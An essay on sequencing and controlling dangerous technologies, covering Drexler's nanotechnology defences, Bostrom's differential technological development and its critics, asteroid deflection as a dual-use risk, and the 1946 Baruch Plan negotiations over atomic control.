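Drexler expected engineers to build "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that put atoms together under the control of a program. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they build proteins from genetic instructions. An assembler that could make almost anything could also copy itself, and the copies could do the same. Thirty doublings would turn one machine into about a billion. If each doubling took twenty minutes, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide, all thirty would take ten hours.

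Such machines would be most dangerous if they could live off ordinary materials outdoors. Drexler imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the gray goo problem. Devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take masses of special hardware and rare isotopes, he wrote, but a single speck made of common elements might destroy all life. He was equally worried about governments. A state with assemblers could build an arsenal in days and fill its territory with miniature listening devices. It would also no longer need most of its workers, so an oppressive government would have less reason to keep them alive.

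Drexler concluded that a verifiable worldwide ban on nanotechnology would almost certainly fail. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes, so negotiators can specify which activities to ban, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits, and he saw no natural place to stop. Inspectors can limit the size of a secret nuclear force because reactors and missiles are large. They could not do this with microscopic replicators, since some laboratory might be close to a breakthrough without anyone else knowing. Verifying a ban would require each side's experts to be constantly inside the other's laboratories, and he observed that in that case the two sides might as well develop the technology together.

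He rejected the other ways of stopping research. A ban in the democracies alone would let a more repressive state take the lead. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries and watching the whole world forever. Universal policing might work, but he thought it would be about as dangerous as the replicators under anything like a modern government. Bostrom later took universal policing more seriously.

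### A leading group, sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler therefore put his hopes in what he called the leading force, the first organization to develop assemblers. He hoped that it would answer to democratic governments and have enough of a lead to be cautious. A dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a system that could stop it, as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. The defence would also have to be made with assemblers, so it could not exist before the weapon became possible. At best, it could exist before anyone outside the leading force had the weapon.

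The group's lead over its nearest rival is thus the warning time, and the time it takes to develop the defence is the build time. Most of Drexler's proposals either lengthen the lead or shorten development.

The group would first make its own replicators harmless. It could keep them behind several walls or in space, give them counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies, and make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. It would then give the public "limited assemblers", which make houses or computers but cannot be reprogrammed to make weapons. With cheap goods available, other groups would have less reason to develop their own assemblers. The group could also destroy its records of how it made the first crude machines.

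Scientists would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler proposed sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. The working space inside would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. Sensors, a diamond shell and a small charge would surround it, and the charge would burn the contents if anyone tried to break in. Only information could leave the laboratory. Anyone, including hobbyists, could then build dangerous replicators inside and test defences against them.

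All this was meant to develop active shields, automated defences that seek out and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. Engineers would run both sides of an arms race inside the sealed laboratories, then test the best designs in Earthlike surroundings in space. Drexler hoped that automated design systems would work a million times faster than human engineers.

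Drexler admitted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields. He argued that shields were possible because organisms have held off bacteria and viruses for a very long time. Defenders also have prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge. The biological analogy is encouraging, but it leaves out the losses along the way. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population and the survivors rebuilt, but a shield against something that could consume the biosphere might have to work the first time. The shields would also not have evolved against real enemies, as immune systems have, and would have been tested only against threats their designers had thought of.

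The plan relies on coercion too. Drexler expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and probably to use it to stop any opponent from catching up. The shields would then have to deal only with whatever people could build in secret. He also wanted the leading force to reassure other governments by being open and leaving them in control of their own territory. These aims seem to conflict, because a government that is forbidden to catch up has lost control of its own laboratories. It might also attack before the leader's advantage is complete.

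### What has changed since 1986

Drexler later changed his mind about the main danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that factories could use molecular machinery without any free-living replicators. The machines could be fixed in place, as in an ordinary factory, and unable to feed on natural materials. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator deliberately, but this would be difficult and there would be little reason to do it. They thought other weapons made with the technology were a bigger concern and recommended treating the problem as one of military competition and arms control.

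This weakens part of the 1986 case against a ban. If no legitimate manufacturer needs a machine that can copy itself outdoors, governments can forbid such machines, as Phoenix and Drexler wanted, without deciding where to stop biochemistry research. Inspectors would still have trouble finding secret machines.

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and chemists have disputed whether one is possible. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that molecular fingers cannot simply pick up atoms and put them in place. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. But protein design, the first step on Drexler's route, has become much easier. In 1986 he wrote that biochemists could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who had worked out how to predict protein structures and design new proteins. A designed protein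 is still a long way from a programmable assembler. A government that took the 1986 warning literally would have spent forty years preparing for a weapon that has not appeared, without the materials to build the shield.

### Bostrom's general rule

Bostrom turned Drexler's proposal into a general principle in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal, whereas imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm. Governments may have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed delaying dangerous technologies and advancing beneficial ones, especially protective ones. He called this differential technological development.

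For nanotechnology, he wanted defences deployed "before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers". The word "many" allows for Drexler's problem that the leading group must have the dangerous capability first. For biotechnology, he recommended developing vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could shorten the time between dangerous replicators and adequate defences.

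Nielsen (2024) quotes the 2002 passage at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* and doubts both halves of it. He thinks Bostrom dismisses partial bans too quickly, noting that the locks on his house are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. Monopolies can also slow the spread of a technology. The Dutch company ASML is practically the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that copying those machines could take well over a decade. He also objects that getting superintelligence early makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as protective, though he has come to think it plausible that such AI may be essential for developing defences.

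### When changing the order can work

Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues set out a more practical version in *Differential technology development*. They wanted governments and research funders to consider technologies as a portfolio, since one can change the risk from another. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps its three kinds of protective technology. Anders Sandberg, one of the five, gives examples of each in a chapter also called *Differential technology development*. The last column of the table applies the scheme to Drexler's plan.

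| Kind | How it lowers the risk | Example | In Drexler's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Code locks on nuclear weapons | Counters that stop replication |
| Defensive technology | Limits the harm and leaves the risky technology as it is | Seat belts and airbags | Active shields |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals | Limited assemblers |

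Sandberg counts tools for verifying compliance as safety technologies, so work on monitoring instruments before a treaty exists would also be an example of the approach.

He thinks that changing the order is most likely to work when people can tell in advance what the protective technology will do. It helps if the technology acts directly on the danger, is simple enough to spread widely, and can itself be made safe. More funding must also be able to speed up its development, which is easier when engineers are improving something that already exists. Active shields would be hard to speed up because every part would have to be invented.

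A better example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects banking and government messages. Mathematicians can see the danger decades ahead because they can work out what such a computer would be able to calculate. Replacement methods run on ordinary machines, and the American standards agency NIST published its first three standards for them in 2024. But these methods need to be in use before the first large quantum computer exists, since spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

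Speeding up a defence has a political advantage over slowing down a weapon, because a delay needs nearly everyone to agree, while a research project may need only one willing sponsor. If ten laboratories can each make a dangerous discovery, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one will is about 40 per cent. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps a useful project. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of supporting a good defence, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent.

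Cutting research also buys less time than one might expect when the field is growing quickly. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about the pace of AI development, can be written as

*e*^(γ*t*) − 1 = *M* × (*e*^(γ*t*₀) − 1).

Here *t*₀ is the date of a milestone at the usual level of effort, *t* is the new date, and γ is the growth rate of the contribution from research resources. *M* is 2 if that contribution is halved. If a milestone is ten years away and the growth rate is 0.3 a year, halving the effort delays it by only 2.2 years, because growing resources soon make up for the cut. By the same formula, doubling the effort on a defence that was also ten years away brings it forward by a little over two years. Doing both opens a gap of about 4.4 years between the two. That could greatly help a vaccine programme that is nearly finished, but it would do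 little for one that had barely begun.

### Knowing early enough what to protect against

All of this depends on foresight, so it faces the Collingridge dilemma. By the time people know what harm a technology does, industries and habits have grown up around it. Sandberg adds that the people affected seldom know about a technology when they could influence it most.

Experts sometimes misjudge which research has military value. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. He was told the work had no significant military value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber. If Cold War censors could miss the military value of this work, a research council deciding which projects to slow down will make mistakes too.

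Some dangers can be predicted from a technology's basic features. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one because they knew how much energy nuclear reactions release. The effect of a laser designed to blind soldiers was just as clear, and governments banned such weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. That ban was easier to achieve than most because few states wanted the weapon.

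Another reply is to let a technology grow only as fast as people can learn about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a model in which a regulator limits how quickly a technology scales up and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. The delay gives the regulator time to learn about the harms and others time to reduce them, which the model assumes is harder once the technology is in large-scale use. This approach makes sense for a product whose harm grows with the number of users, but it doesn't protect against a replicator, because a single escape could do all the damage.

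Funders can also choose defences that do not require an exact forecast. Faster vaccine production, for example, would be useful against many diseases, including natural ones. Drexler's active shields needed a much more specific prediction, so the Collingridge dilemma is a stronger objection to his plan than to Bostrom's biological examples.

### Defences that also help attackers

Even with good foresight, people may disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which would have protected Americans from Soviet missiles. Many analysts thought it would also have made an American first strike more tempting, since the shield could stop whatever Soviet missiles survived the strike. The Soviet Union would have had reason to fear this even if no American president ever considered it. Nielsen points out that vaccines can also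 help an attacker who immunizes its own side before releasing a disease.

In 1986, Drexler proposed a solution to this problem. His space-based system would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not tell one country's missiles from another's. No general would command it from day to day. It would make space dangerous for any attacker to cross, much as mountain ranges once were. Other countries could inspect the main components to confirm what the system would and would not do.

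If it worked as described, the system would remove the unfairness of Reagan's shield, but its builder would still know its weaknesses better than anyone else and might have kept a way to switch it off. Construction would also be dangerous, because each side would wonder whether the half-finished system already favoured the other. A shield that stopped all missiles would leave both countries relying on bombers, submarines or whatever else got through, and one of them might have the advantage in those weapons. Joint inspection could reduce these worries, but Drexler had rejected a ban on nanotechnology partly because such inspection seemed so hard to arrange.

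Nielsen's other examples suggest that whether a technology reduces risk depends heavily on who has it and what institutions surround it. Bostrom listed surveillance among the risk-reducing technologies in 2002, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen concludes that independent evaluators need to review the "risk-reducing" label regularly, and he wonders whether a long-range category with so many disputed cases is useful at all. The label is clearly useful for aircraft safety or fire-resistant building materials, but for a technology that might arrive in forty years, it is little more than a guess about the politics of the time.

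### Safety that invites more risk

A protective technology may also encourage people to do more of the activity it makes safer. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance that an experiment releases a pathogen, and laboratories respond by running three times as many experiments. The total risk goes up by half.

Drexler's sealed laboratories are open to this objection because he wanted everyone, even children, to be able to use them. If each laboratory had only a one in a billion chance per year of letting something out, a hundred million of them would together have a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one escape each year.

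Drexler would have answered by adding more layers. Three independent barriers that each fail once in a thousand times all fail together once in a billion times, and a fourth lowers that to once in a trillion. The yearly risk from all hundred million laboratories would then be about one in ten thousand. This works only if the barriers are independent. Drexler knew that a dozen copies of a part are useless if they share a design error, so he recommended building the layers to different designs.

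People can undermine well-engineered safeguards, though. From the 1960s, American nuclear weapons were supposed to have locks that blocked their use without a code. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed the locks for many years, and that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. Anyone who relied on the locks would have overestimated how safe the weapons were.

How people respond also depends on rivalry. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of technology races, examines when states use a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This gives some support to Drexler's wish for a comfortable lead, but it also means he could not count on caution in a close race between bitter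 enemies, the situation he feared in 1986.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Some economists question whether slowing technology reduces risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that a world that stops inventing still faces its existing dangers. If the annual chance of an existential catastrophe stays constant at any level above zero, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is only about 13.5 per cent.

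Let *A* be the level of technology, δ(*A*) the danger per year at that level, and *Ȧ* the speed of progress. The total danger faced over time is

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

and the probability of surviving forever is *e*^(−*X*). Speed is in the denominator because faster progress means fewer years at each level. If a dangerous stage lasts fifty years at 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe during it is about 9.5 per cent. Crossing the same stage in twenty-five years reduces that to 4.9 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth may bring forward the time when people pay for protection. In an updated abstract from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

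The model's result changes if safety improves with the calendar instead of keeping up with technology. In one example, the danger at any moment is *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is carelessness, which falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the total danger is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 per cent. If technology grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total danger is infinite and nobody survives. Enforcement capacity may also improve with the calendar. If negotiators need fifteen years to agree on inspections however fast the laboratories work, speeding up the laboratories only lengthens the period of exposure.

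The result also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. A world in which many people know how to build a replicator is in danger every year. Building the first one creates a danger at the time, which hurrying may increase. If the danger per year rises with the square of the speed, going twice as fast means four times the danger for half as long, so the total doubles. If it rises only in proportion to the speed, the total stays the same.

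Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology when policymakers balance consumption and safety well. They state that it has no bearing on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development. Differential technology development is a proposal about particular technologies, so the two ideas are compatible. Someone could want faster science overall, with even faster work on defences. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter also questioned the time scale of a 2019 draft, asking why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think in terms of twenty to a hundred.

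In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy reaches a similar conclusion about defence with a different argument. He assumes that large organizations have the newest capabilities and small ones get them *T* years later. If large organizations build the defences and small ones are the attackers, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*, where *g* is the growth rate of science. With a twenty-year delay, the factor is about 1.5 at 2 per cent growth and 2.2 at 4 per cent, so faster science puts defenders further ahead of attackers. If AI gave small organizations immediate access to half of the newest capabilities they lack, the factors would fall to about 1.2 and 1.4.

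Clancy's model helps explain why a lead is valuable, but it only counts capabilities. A defender with twice as many capabilities as the attacker may still lack the one it needs. Faster science also does not lengthen the delay in the model, which stays at *T* years. In Drexler's case, the important question is whether the defender can build a shield within that delay. Faster research would help if it shortened the building time more than it shortened the delay.

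### Asteroid deflection

Building a defence against asteroids early might increase the danger it is meant to reduce. A large asteroid could kill much of the world's population, and engineers can in principle prevent an impact by nudging the asteroid years in advance. But whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push a harmless one towards it. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that this ability would itself be a weapon. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they accepted that the natural risk was real but considered the technology for diverting asteroids even more dangerous. Dandridge Cole had described this possibility by 1964 in a book with Donald Cox, according to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis of whether asteroids could be used as weapons.

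According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan put the chance of needing to deflect a natural asteroid in any fifty-year period at about 1 in 10,000. He thought the chance that somebody would misuse the technology was almost certainly higher. His figure for natural asteroids works out to about 1 in 500,000 per year. If a deliberate impact would be as bad as a natural one, and the defence always worked, the yearly chance of misuse would have to be lower than that for the system to do more good than harm.

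Few people would claim that level of confidence about any weapon, but the probability of misuse is a judgment about human behaviour, whereas the probability of a natural impact comes from counting asteroids and craters. Critics think Sagan's judgment was too pessimistic. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that an asteroid would make a poor weapon because it is indiscriminate, can be used only once and is hard to conceal. A country can threaten its enemies much faster with nuclear missiles. An attacker would also need a deep-space programme, which puts the method out of reach of the lone individuals who worry Bostrom.

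Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is also harder than making it miss. An asteroid on course for the centre of the Earth has to move a little more than the planet's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, to miss. One that would pass at 500,000 kilometres, somewhat beyond the Moon, has to move about eighty times as far to hit, and much more precisely if the target is a particular country. An attacker can compensate by choosing among many asteroids and waiting for one that passes close. Still, the first useful defence need not provide a usable weapon, and the time between the two can be used to agree on who may control the technology.

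In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour. The European Space Agency's Hera mission is due to examine the results in late 2026. DART took about five years from the start of preliminary design to the impact. Only one space agency had to decide to fly it, which makes a safe project easier to carry out but is a drawback if Sagan and Ostro were right about the dangers of deflection technology.

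Telescopes can find threatening asteroids but cannot move them, which allows a different order. If astronomers know decades in advance that a large asteroid will hit, engineers can build the deflector after the warning. An older article in Scientific American predicted that once surveys had found 98 per cent of a group of 4,000 objects, one of the undiscovered ones would hit only about once in five million years. That is a 1 in 100,000 chance over fifty years, a tenth of Sagan's figure. The article concluded that there would then be practically no need to keep nuclear explosives on standby against asteroids. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception because they may give much less notice. Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, whose approach to Jupiter prompted Sagan and Ostro's article, hit the planet sixteen months after astronomers discovered it in March 1993.

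## The Baruch Plan and the dispute over control first or prohibition first

Governments argued about whether an enforcer should come before disarmament well before the atomic bomb existed. In February 1932, delegates from 57 states met in Geneva for a disarmament conference under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. On the 5th, before the general debate began, the French war minister, André Tardieu, surprised them with a plan to arm the League first. Fourteen years later, the United States and the Soviet Union had much the same argument about the atomic bomb.

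### An army for the League

Tardieu's plan, as The Spectator (1932) summarized it, would have given the League sole control of heavy bombers. States would have held their heavy artillery, largest warships and large submarines at the League's disposal. Civil aviation would have come under international management, since an air force could convert airliners into bombers. The League would also have had a police force to threaten or fight an aggressor. According to *Disarmament*, a New Zealand press report from the time (Papers Past), France would reduce its own forces only in return for security guarantees.

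The League was to organize the command of this force, but nobody could agree on who would be in charge. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported an Italian joke that Tardieu, facing 57 armed states, had proposed to create a 58th. The United States would never place its forces at the League's disposal, and the Soviet Union had long warned of a capitalist super-army directed against it. The League's Council normally needed unanimity, so a single member friendly to the aggressor could have blocked the force's deployment. Letting the commander act without unanimity would have alarmed every government that might be outvoted.

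Viscount Cecil, a British champion of the League, complained that the plan "starts at the wrong end". He wanted the French to say first which weapons they would give up. He had reason to be suspicious, because a government that wants to keep its weapons can demand a guarantee that it knows nobody will provide. The article *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French foreign ministry papers that support a contemporary's claim that the plan's drafters "did not mean to disarm at all".

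Soviet delegates had made this complaint in 1930, saying they had always opposed making disarmament conditional on security. But a Soviet draft of 1928, in a collection at the Marxists Internet Archive, provided for early control. It allowed three months to set up an international control commission, which could investigate suspected violations on the spot, and two years to carry out the reductions. The Geneva conference petered out in 1934 without agreement on either the force or the reductions.

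### Ownership in place of inspection

Serious planning for the control of atomic energy began late because the bomb was secret until Hiroshima, though a few insiders had thought about it earlier. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Bush then drew up a plan in stages, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes in a study of the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. Countries would first share basic science and then admit inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

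The order was already a sensitive matter in Washington. The State Department's December 1945 version allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. President Truman was upset when Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, and Byrnes had to put them back. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and told it to work in separate stages, each meant to build enough confidence for the next.

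Byrnes also appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy. It relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government power agency, and their central idea came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, argued that inspection alone would fail. If governments ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to notice small diversions from a lawful business and guess at the intentions behind them. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Any other uranium mine or bomb-material plant would then be illegal, so finding one would be enough to prove a violation.

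The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, they would all start the race for a bomb from roughly the same position. The plan was meant to give clear warning of a seizure, but it contained no punishment for the government responsible. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the omission was deliberate, because penalties would have suggested that the Americans distrusted the Soviet Union. The report therefore raised the chance of detecting a violation but left open Iklé's problem of how to respond to one.

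The report also relied on the consultants' belief that adding another isotope to nuclear fuel could make it useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. The Authority could then safely lease this "denatured" fuel to governments. The consultants admitted that a skilled country might remove the additive. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and other critics soon called the idea impractical, and it has not worked since. The report also left open whether the UN would destroy the American bombs or keep them. If the UN kept them, diplomats would have faced the 1932 question of command again, this time over an atomic force.

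In the covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Famous Trials), Acheson's committee judged that an agency policing nations bound only by a promise to "outlaw" atomic warfare offered "little hope" of security.

### Baruch adds penalties

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which the report had omitted.

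Baruch listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The Soviet Union could have used its Security Council veto to block any penalty against itself. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters because he thought the warning time could be too short for a long debate. Another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized a working plant, and less if it had prepared in secret. He conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb, which suggests that the real warning would have been somewhat longer.

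Critics replied that the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and could even declare war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann had made similar objections. They were right about the most important case, because punishing the Soviet Union for building a bomb would have meant a war or something close to it, however the Security Council voted. Majority voting could have been more useful against a small country with a powerful ally, where the others might have wanted the UN to authorize sanctions. But Baruch had presented the veto to the American public as the central issue, which left him little room to compromise on it.

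The order of events caused as much trouble as the veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was in "effective operation" and the penalties were in place. The Authority would need time to organize, and its charter was to set out the stages, but Baruch gave no dates. Since Washington would have a large say in deciding when the system was adequate, it could have put off disarmament indefinitely.

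### Gromyko reverses the order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention of barely two pages. Its parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop producing them, and to destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. They would have six months to pass laws punishing violators severely, so a country could have destroyed its bombs three months before its rivals made building them a crime.

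The draft did not provide for inspectors. Gromyko wanted to consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force, and he insisted on keeping the veto. He argued for prohibition on the grounds that the General Assembly had already asked for atomic energy to be used only for peace. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that he asked why any country should go on stockpiling bombs if every country agreed with that purpose. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that in late July he denied that the Soviet Union favoured punishment only at the national level, and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could never guarantee peace.

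Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought that inspection was the whole issue and that Gromyko wanted to obscure it. In a June 1946 telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, he suggested offering to discuss controlling all weapons if the Soviet Union would accept unhampered inspection of its military sites and factories. A refusal would expose the Soviet Union. He added that he could not tell how the American public would react to such an offer, given the country's own defence plans. Americans might also have objected to Soviet inspectors in their factories.

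The two orders would have exposed the two countries to very different dangers.

| Stage | Risk to the United States | Risk to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Baruch:** survey of uranium and plants | Small, since it keeps its bombs and goes on making more | Foreigners learn where its mines and plants are |
| **Baruch:** the Authority takes over dangerous plants | Gives up control of its plants and some secrets | Gives up its own bomb project while the American bombs still exist |
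| **Baruch:** disposal of the bombs | Has no bombs if the Authority misses a secret plant | Depends on a body in which America's friends have the majority |
| **Gromyko:** ban and destruction within three months | Destroys its bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union is building | Almost none, since it has no bombs to destroy |
| **Gromyko:** talks about control | Has no bombs left to bargain with | Might have to admit inspectors, but can veto the measures |

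Prohibiting the bomb first, as Gromyko proposed, carried a real risk for the United States, but a smaller one in the short run than it seemed. The United States had only about seven bombs in early 1946, and his draft did not require it to dismantle the plants that made them, so it could have resumed production before any other country began. The danger would have grown with time. Had the convention taken effect at the start of 1947, the Americans would have destroyed their last bomb by the end of March. If Soviet scientists had continued in secret at the pace they actually kept, they would have tested a bomb 29 months later.

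### Did the order sink the plan?

The order of steps matters only to governments that do not trust each other, so questions of sequence and trust are hard to separate. A staged agreement is supposed to help by keeping each early risk small.

Suppose a government would gain 1 unit from a completed agreement and lose 10 if it disarmed and its rival cheated. If it has to carry out the whole agreement in one step, it should agree only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that its rival will comply. If the first step puts only 1 unit at risk, and a rival that honours this step will honour the rest, 50 per cent is enough.

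But a cheat can complete an easy first step too. Suppose a government is 50 per cent sure that its rival is honest, and nine cheats in ten would complete the first step to keep the other side disarming. Seeing the rival complete it should raise the government's confidence only to about 53 per cent. If the step were so demanding that just one cheat in ten would take it, the government's confidence should rise to 91 per cent. The steps that would have built trust in 1946 therefore required sacrifices, such as handing over bombs or opening the Soviet interior to foreigners, and neither government was willing to go first.

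There is some evidence that the order itself did damage. When *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, first attacked the Baruch Plan in detail, it asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Wallace made the same criticism privately to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before the United States decided whether to stay in the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have withdrawn after the survey having given up little.

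If the order of control and prohibition had been the main obstacle, though, the talks should have improved in late 1946, when the Soviet position moved closer to the American one. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Soviet archives to describe the change. In October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

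In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further and proposed an international commission with its own inspectors. They would visit mines and plants periodically, weigh and analyse materials, and make special inspections if they suspected a violation. Governments would still own the plants, and the Security Council, with its veto, would still decide on punishment. The control agreement would follow from the ban. This still differed greatly from the American plan, but it was a large step beyond a draft with no inspectors. By January 1952 Soviet delegates were offering to have the ban and the controls take effect together. There was still no agreement, although by then both countries had bombs and were working on much larger ones.

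The evidence about motives suggests that the dispute was about more than timing. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his government wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up making a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but does not take this as proof that they wanted an agreement or thought one possible.

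American officials were hardly more open to a bargain. According to the Department of Energy history, they disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall plan. By November they were focused on winning the vote. In the *Memorandum by Mr. John G. Ross, Adviser, United States Delegation*, Ross suggested wording a resolution so that other governments would not formally have to vote for the United States or against the Soviet Union. He also worried that popular support for disarmament without safeguards would leave the United States weak relative to the Soviet Union. At the end of December the Commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In its report, the Commission agreed that a ban was essential but wanted it included in a treaty on control. The vote changed nothing because the Soviet Union could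 veto the scheme in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved it. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, or two countries with similar arsenals, which would have made an equal exchange easier to devise. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The Soviet documents support their conclusion. A better sequence might have helped two governments that wanted an agreement and feared being cheated, but in 1946 each preferred having the bomb to any exchange the other would accept.

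### Enforcing by monopoly

Until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to use that position to impose control on everyone else. They included the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifist activity in the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued several times that America and its allies should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, even at the risk of war.

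How far Russell went is disputed. In most of his statements he wanted to threaten the Soviet government and hoped it would give way. A listener at one speech remembered him arguing that America should attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, because a much worse war would otherwise follow. Russell later denied having advocated preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

The American generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay also favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The ultimatum would have filled the largest gap in the Acheson–Lilienthal report by supplying an enforcer that could act without a vote.

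The American monopoly was much less useful for this than it seemed. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with too few crews and aircraft ready to deliver them. In January 1946, one group of war planners had assumed that the air force had 196. Planners also did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, like the neighbour in the wheat-blight example who had an air force but no sampler. The Soviet army, even after demobilizing, could probably have overrun much of Europe and held it for at least a year. By one rough estimate, a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.

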